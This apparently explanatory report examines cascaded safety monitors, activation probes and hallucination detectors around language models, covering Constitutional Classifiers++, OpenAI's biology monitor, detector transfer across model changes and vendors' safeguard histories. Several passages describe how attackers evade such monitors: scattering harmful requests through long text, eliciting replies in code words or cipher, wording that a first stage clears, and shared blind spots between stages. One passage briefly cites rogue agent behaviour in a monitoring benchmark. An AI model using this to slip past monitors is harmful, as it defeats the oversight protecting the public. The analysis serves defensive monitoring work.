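A router, by contrast, picks one model for each question before any model has answered. Dekoninck, Baader and Vechev (2024), in *A Unified Approach to Routing and Cascading for LLMs*, proved that the best router essentially picks the model with the highest value of

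estimated quality − λ × estimated cost,

where λ depends on the budget. If a small model has quality 0.7 at a cost of 1 and a large one 0.9 at a cost of 10, the large model wins at λ = 0.01 (0.80 against 0.69) and the small one at λ = 0.05 (0.65 against 0.40).

Dekoninck and colleagues also combined routing and cascading in a method called "cascade routing", which can start with any model and keep switching until an answer is good enough. It improved performance by up to 8% on RouterBench, a benchmark for choosing among models, and by 14% on SWE-Bench, a set of software repair tasks. The results depended mainly on how well the system could estimate the quality of answers. A router needs a good estimate before the model answers. A cascade needs one afterwards, and they found that without it a cascade gains little, even if its models differ greatly in size.

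### Why catching harm is different

A cascade built to save money can accept a few bad answers if the average stays high, but average accuracy is misleading for a safety cascade because harm is usually so rare that a first stage could clear everything and still be right almost every time. A team building one therefore has to set the recall it requires and then look for the cheapest cascade that achieves it.

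Ordinary customers also have no reason to word a question so that the cheap model handles it, but attackers will look for wording that the first stage clears.

Whether a small model is accurate enough for the first stage depends on the attack. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, two types of monitor kept an AUROC of at least 90% with a 2-billion-parameter model on attacks that split a harmful task into parts. On injected instructions, the AUROC of the better of the two fell from 98% with a 27-billion-parameter model to 81% with the 2-billion-parameter model.

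### Constitutional Classifiers++

Anthropic's 2025 monitors, one for prompts and one for replies, had two weaknesses. Attackers could scatter the pieces of a harmful request through a long harmless text. They could also get the model to reply in metaphors or code words, which appeared harmless without the prompt. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced the pair with a single "exchange classifier" that evaluates the reply together with the prompt. It was harder to evade but needed 50% more compute.

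The cascade's first stage was a model about a third the size of the second, an exchange classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5. The first stage sent about 10% of traffic to the second and accounted for about 77% of the total cost. The cascade cost 5.4 times less than the original exchange classifier, but a factor of 3 came from a newer, more efficient second stage, and only the remaining factor of roughly 2 came from the cascade itself.

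The final system replaces the small first-stage model with a linear probe. After each token, the probe multiplies the guarded model's activations by fixed weights and adds up the results. The guarded model already computes those activations, so the probe adds almost no computation. For an open model with 27 billion parameters, the paper estimates that a probe takes 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier.

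In training the probe, the researchers averaged its scores over 16 tokens so that one odd token wouldn't raise an alarm. They also gave most weight to the tokens with the highest harm scores, so that the probe wouldn't learn to treat the harmless opening of a harmful reply as suspicious.

The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to a second-stage classifier. For those exchanges, the system adds 0.55 times the probe's score to 0.45 times the classifier's score and refuses if the total exceeds a threshold.

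The table compares the four systems. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that gets answers to at least six of eight dangerous questions, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | Computing (2025 design = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attack attempts | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design, two classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
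| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with probe | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The savings fit the cost formula. The two-stage cascade used about 6.4 of its 27.8 units to run the second stage on 10% of traffic. Running that stage on 5.5% of traffic would take 3.5 units, which equals the total for the system with the probe.

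The refusal rate comes from a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, during which the system ran without affecting users. Of every million queries, it would have sent about 55,000 to the second stage and refused 500. Cunningham and colleagues compare this 0.05% rate with the 0.38% published for the 2025 monitors. But their own version of the 2025 design refused only 0.073% of queries, and the final system refused slightly more than the two systems before it.

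The evidence that the probe made the system more robust is thin. If the final system had been no better than the 2025 design, attackers would have found 3.7 vulnerabilities on average in 198,000 attempts, with about a 12% chance of finding at most one. The guarded model, some of the questions and the rewards also changed between tests. Vulnerabilities per attempt depend on who is attacking, so they do not measure recall. In 1,736 hours, nobody in the bounty programme found an attack on the final system that worked on all eight questions. The same was true of the two-stage cascade when measured against full detail, but experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for it, with much effort and automated tools.

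### What a probe costs in portability

The second-stage classifier takes text as input, so it can stay in place when the guarded model changes. The probe uses the model's activations, so it needs refitting for each new model, as the Mahalanobis detector does. Its threshold and its weight in the final score may also need resetting.

Refitting the probe to a new model is a small job for a developer. Cunningham and colleagues trained their probe on about a quarter of the exchanges they had prepared for the other classifiers. The labels describe the text, so the developer can reuse them, run the same exchanges through the new model and fit new weights. A pharmacy that buys its model through an API can't do this.

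Outside Anthropic, *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) had already used probes as a first stage before language-model monitors, and *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces this cascade design to Viola and Jones. *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025) reports preliminary experiments in which activation probes outperformed much larger external language models. But good results on one model don't show that a probe will work on others. The probes in *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) reached F1 scores of 83% to 99% on three benchmarks, all with Llama-3.1-8B, and the paper lists transfer to other models as untested.

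### OpenAI's two-tier biology monitor

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes a two-stage monitor. A fast classifier first decides whether content is about biology, rather than whether it is harmful. If it is about biology, a reasoning model decides whether it falls into a forbidden category, such as help with designing or spreading a pathogen. The monitor covers all of the agent's traffic and checks users' messages, calls to outside tools and final replies.

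| Stage | Task | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic classifier | Tell biology from other subjects | 96.0% | 73.7% |
| Reasoning monitor | Tell dangerous biology from other biology | 83.8% | 64.7% |

The two recalls were measured on different kinds of content, so multiplying them to get 80% does not give the share of dangerous content the system catches. The first stage passed on 96.0% of all biology content in a sample meant to represent real traffic. Dangerous requests may be easier to recognise as biology than average, or harder if an attacker disguises them. The reasoning monitor's 83.8% comes from a deliberately hard set of borderline cases and of jailbreaks that an earlier version of the monitor had missed. It would probably do better on ordinary attempts.

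The first stage's figures imply that it passes on about 1.3 items for each one that is really about biology (0.960/0.737). The card doesn't give the system's compute use or refusal rate, so nobody outside OpenAI can compare it with Anthropic's system on either measure.

The UK AI Security Institute, which had access to the monitor's policy and reasoning, found seven universal attacks over four rounds of testing, and OpenAI patched them.

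This design doesn't depend on the guarded model's activations. OpenAI treated its GPT-5 reasoning model as carrying the same biological risk level. Cunningham and colleagues quote the GPT-5 system card's description of the same kind of topic classifier. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes the model's overall safety approach as similar to that of earlier models in the series. The architecture therefore seems to have lasted through several models, although OpenAI may have retrained the classifiers each time.

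### Misses and shared errors

The pharmacy's cascade can catch at most the 98% of harmful messages that its first stage flags, however good the second stage is. The missed ones are very hard to find later. In the example with a million messages, only 2 of the roughly 950,000 messages that the first stage cleared are harmful. Sending a random 1% of cleared messages to the second stage would add about 10% to the bill and find roughly one miss for every 50 million messages the cascade handles. The pharmacy has to estimate the first stage's recall from a separate set of known harmful messages, and the quality of that set limits the quality of the estimate.

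A team also can't test each stage separately and multiply the results, because the formulas use rates for the inputs that reach each stage. Suppose a cascade blocks a message only if both stages flag it. If the first stage misses 2 of 100 harmful messages and the second, tested alone, misses 5, the cascade catches 95 when the 2 are among the 5 and 93 when the misses don't overlap. The second stage in such a cascade saves money and removes false alarms but never adds recall, and an attacker needs to fool only one of the two stages.

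Shared errors have a larger effect on the false-positive rate. If the first stage flags 5% of harmless messages and the second, tested alone, flags 2%, independent errors would give a combined rate of 0.1%. But a harmless question about how hospitals test for spiked drinks could trigger both stages. If the first stage flags every harmless message that the second does, the combined rate is 2%, twenty times as high.

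Shared blind spots matter for recall when one stage is supposed to catch what another misses, as in the weighted score of Constitutional Classifiers++. If the probe gives an exchange a score of +4 and the classifier gives it −2, the weighted total is +1.3, so the probe can outweigh the classifier's mistake. This works only if the two make different mistakes. On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attacks, the Haiku-based classifier's scores were less correlated with the probe's than with another text classifier's, and combining it with the probe stopped more attacks than combining it with the other text classifier. The researchers chose the weights on the same test data, so the gain may be slightly overstated, though equal weights did nearly as well. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* cites another study in which probes were a better defence than language models against attacks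 written in cipher. But Anthropic trained the probe and the classifier on examples from the same written policy, so both could miss a kind of harm that the policy omits.

### Thresholds and changing traffic

The cost of a cascade depends on how much traffic the first stage flags. If a new weight-loss drug brings in many unusual questions and the flagged share rises from 5% to 15%, the pharmacy's cost doubles from 2 to 4 units per message, even if the share of harmful messages hasn't risen. A team with a fixed budget might then raise the first stage's threshold, which would lower its recall.

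A threshold set on one kind of traffic can produce a different refusal rate on another. Cunningham and colleagues set both the 2025 design and the exchange classifier to refuse 0.1% of a public collection of chats. On Anthropic's own traffic, the 2025 design refused 0.073% and the exchange classifier refused 0.038%.

Spending on a cascade is also a poor indicator of rising harm. *StepShield* (2026) tested a cascade for monitoring agents in which fixed text patterns settled 74.2% of steps for free and GPT-4.1-mini judged the rest. When the rate of rogue behaviour rose from 1% to 20%, the share of steps that needed the language model rose only from 25.1% to 26.9%. This keeps costs predictable, but a team that watched only its spending would hardly notice a twentyfold increase in rogue behaviour. A fall in the share sent to the language model would look like a saving, but it might mean that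 the first stage had started to clear harmful messages.

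## Experiments that change the model beneath a fixed wrapper

A cascade's cost and recall can change because customers send different messages or because the developer replaces the guarded model. To measure the effect of replacing the model, a researcher fits a wrapper to one model, freezes the wrapper, puts another model underneath and repeats the same test. Most benchmarks instead fit a new wrapper to each model they compare, which shows whether a recipe works on many models but not how an existing wrapper performs after the developer replaces the model beneath it.

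A complete experiment takes three measurements. Suppose the pharmacy's sets of candidate medicines contain the right one 90% of the time with the old model, 70% with the new model and the old threshold, and 89% with the new model and a refitted threshold. Keeping the old threshold with the new model then lowers coverage by 20 points, and refitting it recovers 19 of them.

The model can change in several ways. Fine-tuning adjusts the weights of an existing model, usually slightly. A new release in the same family, such as the step from Llama 2 to Llama 3, keeps the name and much of the design, but the developer may have trained the weights from scratch. A model from a different family can also differ in its architecture, its training data and the number of activations in each layer. In simulated drift, the researcher adds noise to stored activations as a stand-in for an update, without changing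 the model itself. A wrapper may still work after fine-tuning but fail on a different family, so researchers need to test each kind of change separately.

### Fine-tuning: coverage falls while accuracy holds

Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *Continual Calibration*, fine-tuned five language models of 410 million to 8 billion parameters on sequences of tasks and tested conformal thresholds set before the fine-tuning. They used LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged, with 10,000 training examples per task. Seven of the eight sequences used tasks with fixed lists of answers. These tasks included legal and medical multiple-choice questions, news topics, and six short language tests from the GLUE benchmark. The eighth sequence, writing code, was exploratory. The nonconformity score was the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to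 an answer, and the target coverage was 90%.

The most extreme case was Llama-3 8B on the GLUE sequence, where coverage fell from 92% to 61% while accuracy stayed within three points of its starting value. The table gives average losses over the seven sequences, in percentage points.

| Guarded model | Coverage lost, old threshold | Accuracy lost | Coverage lost, refitted threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
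| Pythia-410M | 21 | 8 | 2 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 18 | 6 | 1 |
| Llama-3 1B | 18 | 5 | 1 |
| Llama-3 8B | 25 | 4 | 1 |
| Mistral 7B | 22 | 4 | 1 |

Coverage can fall while accuracy stays the same because coverage depends on the model's probabilities and accuracy depends only on its first choice. Suppose the pharmacy's old model ranks the right medicine first for 70% of descriptions. For another 20%, it ranks the right medicine second with a probability of at least 0.15, which is enough to get into the set, so coverage is 90%. An updated model ranks the medicines in the same order but gives its first choice a higher probability, so its second choices all drop below 0.15. Accuracy is still 70%, but coverage falls to 70%.

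The largest single drop in the study probably happened this way. Pythia-1.4B was first fine-tuned to label sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. Its coverage on MNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, then fell from 87% to 34%. Its MNLI accuracy changed by only two points, but it had started at 30%, and guessing among three labels gives 33%, so the model had no skill to lose. Before the fine-tuning, its prediction sets were probably large enough to include the right label often despite the low accuracy. Afterwards, they probably contained little more than its top prediction. On two other GLUE tests with two labels each, where guessing gives 50%, the model started at 39% and 49%. Pythia's accuracy therefore held partly because it was already no better than guessing.

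An old threshold can also become too loose. By the end of the same sequence, coverage on MNLI was 100%, probably because most sets listed all three possible answers. A team that checked only for low coverage would miss this.

Shihab and colleagues suggest that larger models are more vulnerable because their probabilities are more concentrated, so a small change in the weights changes the scores more. Llama-3 8B did lose the most coverage and the least accuracy. But the smallest model lost more coverage than the two next-smallest, and five models from three families are too few to separate the effects of size and family.

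They also tried ten training methods that help a model keep its earlier skills. On a sequence that mixed several kinds of task, ordinary fine-tuning lowered Llama-3 8B's accuracy by 8.3 points and its coverage by 33.1 points. Mixing in 5% of the earlier training data reduced the accuracy loss to 1.7 points, but coverage still fell by 22.8 points. The pharmacy therefore learns little about its threshold from a developer's assurance that an update preserved accuracy.

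### What a new threshold repairs

On the same mixed sequence, Shihab and colleagues compared several ways of repairing the wrapper after fine-tuning.

| Repair | Coverage lost (points) |
|---|---|
| None | 33.1 |
| One threshold, from the latest task's examples | 12.8 |
| Rescaled probabilities for each task | 11.4 |
| One threshold, from all tasks' examples together | 5.6 |
| A threshold for each task, from 200 examples each | 1.8 |
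| A threshold for each task, from 1,000 fresh examples each | 1.1 |

A pooled threshold gives the right coverage only on average across tasks, so the pharmacy would do better to keep separate calibration sets for pill descriptions and dose questions.

The conformal proof guarantees no loss on average after a refit, so the remaining 1.8 points need explaining. With 200 examples, the standard deviation of coverage across calibration sets is about 2.1 points. If the study counted deviations in either direction, chance alone would produce an average of about 1.7 points. But chance may not explain everything, because the loss shrank eightfold between 50 examples and 1,000, from 4.8 points to 0.6, and chance variation would shrink only about 4.5-fold.

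The paper's comparison of methods lists an accuracy loss of 1.9 points for refitting the threshold, compared with 8.3 for doing nothing. The 1.9 can't be right as labelled, because a new threshold doesn't change the model's answers, and another table in the paper puts the accuracy loss after refitting at 8 points. The coverage figures agree in both places.

Shihab and colleagues then looked for what predicts the loss of coverage. For each task and step of Pythia-1.4B's GLUE sequence, they used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic to measure how far the distribution of nonconformity scores had moved. This drift explained 89% of the variance in coverage changes, while the change in accuracy explained 18%.

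Part of that relationship holds by definition. Coverage is the share of right answers whose scores are at or below the threshold, so a change in coverage is the gap between the old and new shares at that cut-off. The statistic is the largest such gap at any cut-off, so it can never be smaller than the change in coverage. The comparison still shows that accuracy is a poor measure to monitor. But computing score drift requires the right answers, and a team that has those can refit the threshold instead.

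The experiment fine-tuned fairly small models on tasks mostly unrelated to the ones that lost coverage, rather than replacing one generation of model with the next. A new commercial release changes far more of the weights, but its developer also tests it on the kinds of work customers do, so the loss of coverage could be larger or smaller than 20 points. The benefit of refitting is more certain, because the proof behind it holds for any model.

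### Simulated drift in embeddings

Unlike a conformal threshold, which is a single number, a linear classifier trained on a model's embeddings has a weight for each of several hundred coordinates, and a model update can disturb all of them. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026, *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*) trained such a classifier on 7,000 online comments to detect toxic ones, using embeddings from a small Qwen model. They scaled every embedding to length 1 and disturbed those of 2,000 test comments without changing the classifier. AUROC fell from about 85% to 50% at a drift setting σ of roughly 0.02, which the abstract equates with turning the embeddings by about 1 degree. If a turn that small were enough, almost any update would break a classifier of this type.

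The paper's definitions don't support the figure of 1 degree. The paper uses σ for three different disturbances, whose formulas give the angles below.

| Kind of drift | What it does to an embedding | Turn at σ = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | Adds independent noise to each of 896 coordinates | About 31° |
| Directional | Adds one fixed vector of length σ, the same for every comment | About 1° |
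| Rotation | Turns all embeddings part of the way towards a random rotation | About 2° |

Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 in each of 896 coordinates has a length of 0.02 × √896, or about 0.6. The embedding has length 1 and the noise is nearly at right angles to it, so adding the noise rotates the embedding by arctan(0.6), or 31 degrees. A typical coordinate of the embedding is about 0.033, so the noise is 60% as large.

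Only directional drift matches the abstract, and it should barely affect AUROC. It adds the same vector to every embedding, so a linear classifier's score shifts by almost the same amount for every comment and the ranking barely changes. Accuracy could fall sharply, because a fixed cut-off might leave nearly all the comments on one side. But the paper reports that AUROC fell to between 46% and 52% under all three kinds of drift at their largest settings.

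The drop is also too sudden to come from Gaussian noise alone. According to Sahoo and colleagues, AUROC fell by less than 5% when σ was below 0.01 but was 49.75% when σ was 0.028. The variance of the noise grows with the square of σ, so it is about eight times as large at 0.028 as at 0.01. If the scores in each class follow a bell curve, a classifier that lost no more than five points at 0.01 should still have an AUROC of roughly 70% at 0.028. Something else may have contributed to the collapse, such as an error in how the code handled the noisy embeddings.

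The study can't show how fragile these classifiers are when a developer updates a model. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that real updates may produce a different kind of drift, and that nobody knows how large it usually is. They also conclude that instruction tuning makes toxic comments harder to separate from harmless ones, but their instruction-tuned model had 4 billion parameters and their base model 0.6 billion, so the difference in size could explain the result.

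The finding about confidence is more credible. When the classifier's accuracy had fallen to about 52%, its average confidence was still 73%, down from 85%, and it made 72% of its errors with confidence above 80%. Random noise can push a linear score further from zero as well as closer to it, and a score far from zero means high confidence even if its sign is wrong. A team that monitored only average confidence could easily miss this failure, but with 100 labelled comments it could easily tell an accuracy of 52% from one of 75%.

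### Moving an activation detector to another model

The evidence from real models is clearer for changes between model families. *CHORD* (Deng, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested hallucination detectors, which estimate whether a model's answer is false. The researchers trained a small network on one model's activations and applied it to another's. The models had different numbers of activations per layer, so the shorter lists were padded with zeros. In all five pairs of models, AUROC was between 47% and 52%, no better than guessing.

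One reason is that training assigns no fixed meaning to a coordinate, so the 17th activation in one model has no particular connection with the 17th in another. The models also arranged the answers differently. For each of 5,000 answers, the researchers listed the ten others with the most similar activations in each model, and the two models' lists overlapped by only 3% to 11%.

In a larger test with eight models, Deng and colleagues trained detectors on two families and tested them on a third. The table gives the range of average AUROC over seven benchmarks.

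| Method | Access to the new model | AUROC on an unseen family |
|---|---|---|
| Four earlier detectors trained on internal states | White-box | 49–52% |
| Stated confidence | Black-box | 52–55% |
| Perplexity | Grey-box | 64–67% |
| Semantic entropy | Grey-box | 69–72% |
| CHORD | White-box | About 80% |

Semantic entropy beat the earlier trained detectors because it has no weights fitted to a particular model. Its threshold still needs refitting.

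CHORD, the researchers' own method, represents each reply as a graph whose links record how far apart the activations are at different words, layers and groups of coordinates, so it doesn't rely only on individual activation values. Even a simple version with fixed formulas reached 69% to 73% on a new model. The full version learns which relationships matter. During training, it repeatedly treats one of the source models as unseen and keeps the changes that help on that model. CHORD needs no labels from the new model, but it needs the model's activations, so a pharmacy that buys its model through an API can't use it.

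### Detectors that read the text

*Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) seems at first to contradict those results. For each of five open models, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues trained a probe on the model's activations to flag invented names, dates and citations in its long replies. They then tested each probe on replies from the other four models. AUROC was typically within 2 to 4 points of its value on replies from the probe's own model.

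The probes transferred because each one used only activations from the model it was trained on. To check a reply from model B, the detector runs the text through the probe's own model, A, and applies the probe to A's activations. The detector therefore needs white-box access to A but only black-box access to B. The pharmacy could run an open Llama model with a probe and use it to check replies from any API. It would have to pay for the extra computing, because a probe is nearly free only when it uses activations from the model that writes the reply.

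The best probes in the study used LoRA adapters, which slightly change the host model. If the host is a separate model that only reads replies, the change does not affect the replies customers receive. Even these probes caught only about 70% of invented details in long replies while falsely flagging 10% of genuine ones.

Probes on larger readers performed better, but all the probes did worse on replies from larger models. Obeso and colleagues suggest that larger models state true facts that a smaller reader doesn't know and so can't tell from made-up ones. If so, a reader that the pharmacy never replaces will become less useful as the guarded model improves.

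The labels also transferred between models. Training a probe for Mistral-Small-24B on labelled replies from Llama-3.1-8B instead of Mistral's own changed its performance by at most 2 points. For three of the models, 2,000 labelled replies were enough to train a probe with an AUROC of 87% to 90%. Claude 4 Sonnet labelled the replies using web search, and its labels matched a human annotator's in 84% of 50 sampled cases. Labelling errors therefore limit both how well the probes can be trained and how accurately their performance can be measured.

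A detector can also depend on which model wrote its training text. In *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Min, Pang and colleagues (2026) trained small Qwen3 models to mark the wrong parts of mathematical solutions, using only solutions written by GPT-4o-mini. They report that the largest detector, with 8 billion parameters, also worked well on solutions from Claude 3.5 Haiku and Qwen2.5-7B, but its F1 was only 41 out of 100 on those from Gemini 2.0 Flash, compared with 65 on those from GPT-4o-mini.

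New training data did little to close that gap. When Min and colleagues added Gemini's solutions and programming examples to the training data, F1 on Gemini's mathematics rose only from 41 to 42. The same additions raised F1 from 22 to 68 on one set of programming problems solved by Gemini. The extra examples therefore helped the detector with a new subject but barely helped it find Gemini's mathematical mistakes. Those mistakes may be harder to spot, which would fit the weaker results Obeso's group had on larger models. If so, the pharmacy would need a more capable detector rather than more labels.

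Training separate detectors and merging their weights takes fewer resources than retraining on the combined data, but it worked much less well. With one merging method, the detector wrongly flagged about 73% of the text in Gemini's correct mathematical solutions.

Text-based detectors can also fail when the subject changes. In *HalluPeer*, Lin, Yao and colleagues (2026) inserted factual errors into scientific peer reviews and tested four text-based verifiers built for other kinds of documents. The verifiers' verdicts on whole reviews correlated with the truth at 0.03 or less. Fine-tuning on peer reviews improved detection substantially, and Lin and colleagues report that the result held when a different model wrote the errors.

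### Successive Llama releases

Two studies tested the same detectors on more than one Llama release. Obeso and colleagues compared Llama-3.1-8B with Llama-3.3-70B, which is newer and much larger. On trivia questions, the AUROC of semantic entropy fell from 91% to 81%, and that of perplexity fell from 90% to 81%. Neither score requires training or new labels. A linear probe trained separately for each model improved from 92% to 95%.

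That decline may not be general. Deng and colleagues found that semantic entropy had an AUROC of 71% on trivia questions with the first model and 72% with the second. The two groups prepared and labelled the answers differently, which could explain why these scores were lower and why they did not decline.

A detector can also appear to carry over to a new release for the wrong reason. Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, examined ReDeEP, a white-box method for detecting replies that depart from documents supplied with the question. They applied it separately to Llama-2 7B and Llama-3 8B on a three-task benchmark. The hallucination rate is the share of replies that human annotators marked as departing from the documents.

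| Task | AUROC, Llama-2 7B | AUROC, Llama-3 8B | Hallucination rate, Llama-2 7B | Hallucination rate, Llama-3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing from structured data | 40% | 51% | 86% | 88% |
| Answering questions | 64% | 60% | 52% | 52% |
| Summarising | 58% | 56% | 46% | 22% |
| All tasks together | 73% | 75% | | |

The detector's overall score, in the bottom row, is high and about the same on both releases, but its scores within each task were much lower. At writing from data, it was no better than guessing on either release. The overall score is high mainly because replies written from data are nearly always faulty, so recognising the task is almost enough to achieve it. On Llama-2 7B, flagging every reply written from data and no others gave an AUROC of 71%. The difference in fault rates between tasks persisted in the next release, which kept the detector's overall score high.

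The hallucination rate in summaries fell by more than half between the two releases, so even if a detector worked equally well on both models, a larger share of its alarms would be false on the newer one.

Dubanowska and colleagues also trained simple classifiers on activations and tested them on a different dataset without changing the model. AUROC was again close to 50%. An activation detector can therefore fail because the questions changed, so a team that replaces the model and expands the service in the same week won't know which change caused a failure.

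None of these studies trained an activation detector on one Llama release and tested it unchanged on the next. Activations stay fairly similar after fine-tuning, but a detector trained on one model family can't be used on another's activations. A new release in the same family could fall anywhere between these two cases, so it is prudent to refit the detector.

### Maintenance after a model change

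A wrapper that reads the guarded model's activations needs refitting when that model is replaced. The team can keep the wrapper's labels if they describe the question, but needs new ones if they describe whether the old model's answers were right.

| Wrapper | After the guarded model changes | Labelled data |
|---|---|---|
| Conformal sets from a fixed list of answers | Rerun the stored questions and refit a threshold for each task | About 200 per task, reusable |
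| Conformal filter for claims | Generate new replies and refit the threshold | New labels for every claim in a few hundred replies |
| Abstention score | Compare scores again, then refit the threshold | New labels, enough to include about 60 wrong answers |
| Probe for harmful content in the guarded model | Retrain on the new activations | Reusable, because the labels describe the text |
| Probe for the model's own errors | Retrain on the new activations | New labels, up to about 2,000 replies |
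| Text monitor, or a probe on a separate reader | Keep it, but test it on the new model's replies | About 100 harmful or false replies, plus a check of what it flags |
| Scope detector with its own encoder | Nothing, unless the encoder also changes | None |
| Baseline for an agent's behaviour | Rebuild it from the new agent's runs | Judgments of which runs succeeded |

These amounts are estimates, and the one for abstention depends heavily on the model's error rate. With 60 wrong answers among 500, the margin of error on an AUROC of 80% is about 7 points. That is precise enough to detect that a score has stopped working, but not to choose between two similar scores. If the new model errs on 12% of questions, the pharmacist has to label 500 answers to find 60 wrong ones, which takes 25 hours at three minutes each. If it errs on 2%, the pharmacist has to label 3,000 answers, which takes 150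 hours, or nearly four weeks of full-time work within a notice period of 60 days. A better model therefore makes the abstention wrapper less necessary but slower to check. Automatic grading against reference answers avoids most of this work, if the team accepts the errors that lenient grading introduces.

Testing a text monitor has a similar difficulty. Measuring a recall of about 95% to within roughly 4 points takes 100 harmful replies, but a new model that refuses nearly every dangerous request will produce few. The team can add harmful replies from other models, but these may differ in style from the ones the monitor has to catch. False alarms take less work to check, because the pharmacist only has to read the replies the monitor flagged.

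In a cascade, the team follows the rule for each stage and then resets the threshold that decides how much traffic passes between them.

A provider may also change a model without announcing a new version. The pharmacy can detect some of these changes by rerunning its stored calibration questions. With 200 examples and a 90% target, the threshold is the 181st smallest score, so on the day the team sets it, 181 of the 200 right answers score at or below it (ignoring ties). If the team reruns the same questions every week and the count falls to 165, the model's scores have changed. The team can't conclude this from an alarm on live traffic, because a change in customers' questions can also set it off. The weekly check takes 200 queries and no new labels, and the team can refit the threshold from those results alone.

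## The record of monitors and filters in deployed systems

A company that builds a model can maintain a wrapper around it more easily than its customers can, because the company can read the model's activations and decides when the model changes. OpenAI and Anthropic have kept the general design of their monitors since 2025 but have rebuilt many of the trained parts, according to the system cards, or safety reports, that they publish with each major model.

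### OpenAI's monitors from ChatGPT agent to GPT-6 Astra

In 2025, OpenAI guarded ChatGPT agent with a fast topic classifier, followed by a reasoning model that applied the policy. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the same two stages in the same order.

| Part | ChatGPT agent, 2025 | GPT-6 Astra, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Biology | Biology, chemistry and cybersecurity |
| First stage | Topic classifier | Updated topic classifier, plus classifiers that read activations |
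| Second stage | Reasoning model that applies the policy | The same role, with a specially trained reasoning model |

Content goes on to Astra's second stage if any first-stage classifier flags it, so harmful content should be less likely to slip through unchecked. The 2025 topic classifier missed 4% of biology content. Adding an activation classifier that caught 90% of those misses would lower the figure to 0.4%, though it would help less if both classifiers tended to miss the same content. Adding it would also send more harmless content to the second stage.

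OpenAI introduced activation classifiers with GPT-5.6 and uses them for higher-risk cases. If the activations suggest that the model is about to write something harmful, the system pauses the reply while a separate check determines whether the content is harmful. The reply then resumes or stops, so a customer is less likely to read something harmful before the monitor acts.

OpenAI trains and tunes these classifiers separately for each model because activation patterns differ between models, as they did in the experiments that transferred detectors. In September 2026, OpenAI released two cheaper models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and assigned them the same risk levels and safeguards as their GPT-5.6 counterparts. Any activation classifiers among those safeguards would have needed new weights, even if the policy and the order of the checks stayed the same.

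In OpenAI's offline tests, the reasoning monitor performed about as well as it had for GPT-5.5. This would be good evidence that the monitor still works on a different model if OpenAI had left it unchanged, but OpenAI may have retrained it.

The design has also spread to cybersecurity, where OpenAI says it is applying the principle it followed for biology in 2025. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), it has strengthened its cyber safeguards with every launch since February 2026. A developer that keeps the same design therefore still has work to do at each release.

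### Anthropic's classifiers since Claude Opus 4

Claude Opus 4 was the first model that Anthropic released under its AI Safety Level 3 standard, which aims to prevent catastrophic misuse and theft of the model's weights. Anthropic adopted the standard as a precaution, before determining whether Opus 4 was capable enough to require it (Anthropic, *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, 2025).

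Anthropic planned a wrapper in which classifiers would block dangerous replies in real time, more powerful classifiers would look for jailbreaks offline, and some users would get access without the blocking. Techzim's *Claude Opus 4 Pushes Boundaries* (2025) reports Anthropic's finding that the safeguards blocked every harmful response when Anthropic re-ran biology prompts that had broken its rules. This shows that the safeguards handled known failures. Even on new prompts, zero failures in 100 tries would be consistent with a true failure rate of up to 3%.

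Anthropic still used both the real-time classifiers and the exemptions in June 2026, when it released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to vetted partners. The range of forbidden topics had grown. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from deeplearning.ai, lists cybersecurity, biology, chemistry, building frontier AI models, and distillation (training another model on Claude's answers).

Anthropic, like OpenAI, chooses a model's safeguards based on how capable the model is. For example, it gave Claude Sonnet 5 cyber safeguards similar to those of Opus 4.7 and 4.8 because Sonnet 5 was much less capable at cyber tasks than Mythos 5. A new model therefore doesn't always need stronger safeguards than the last one.

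Anthropic has also changed what its classifiers should block. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes Claude Opus 5 as an upgrade to Opus 4.8. According to the security vendor NeuralTrust, Opus 5's cyber safeguards let every user look for vulnerabilities in source code but block the same work on compiled programs, which is more useful to attackers. NeuralTrust also describes the safeguards as using a probe followed by a language-model classifier, as in Constitutional Classifiers++.

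A policy change creates maintenance work even if the guarded model stays the same. When a developer replaces the model, it can reuse labels that describe a text, but only if that text is still classified the same way under the policy. If the policy now allows users to search source code for bugs, the developer has to relabel every training example that marked such a search as harmful. The pharmacy would face the same task if a regulator let it give advice it previously had to refuse.

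Users' objections can also force a change. Fable 5 came with a safeguard against helping people build frontier AI models. According to the newsletter thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the safeguard altered prompts or steered the model's activations without telling the user, and Anthropic withdrew it within 48 hours of a strongly negative reaction. According to Anthropic's change log, the replacement passes these requests to an Opus model. The replacement is closer to a wrapper in the strict sense, because steering activations changes how the model processes a prompt.

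### Fable and Mythos: one model with and without the classifiers

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights, but Fable has extra classifiers around it. When a classifier flags a prompt, Fable either refuses or passes the prompt to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8. The two systems allow an unusually direct comparison of one model with and without much of its wrapper.

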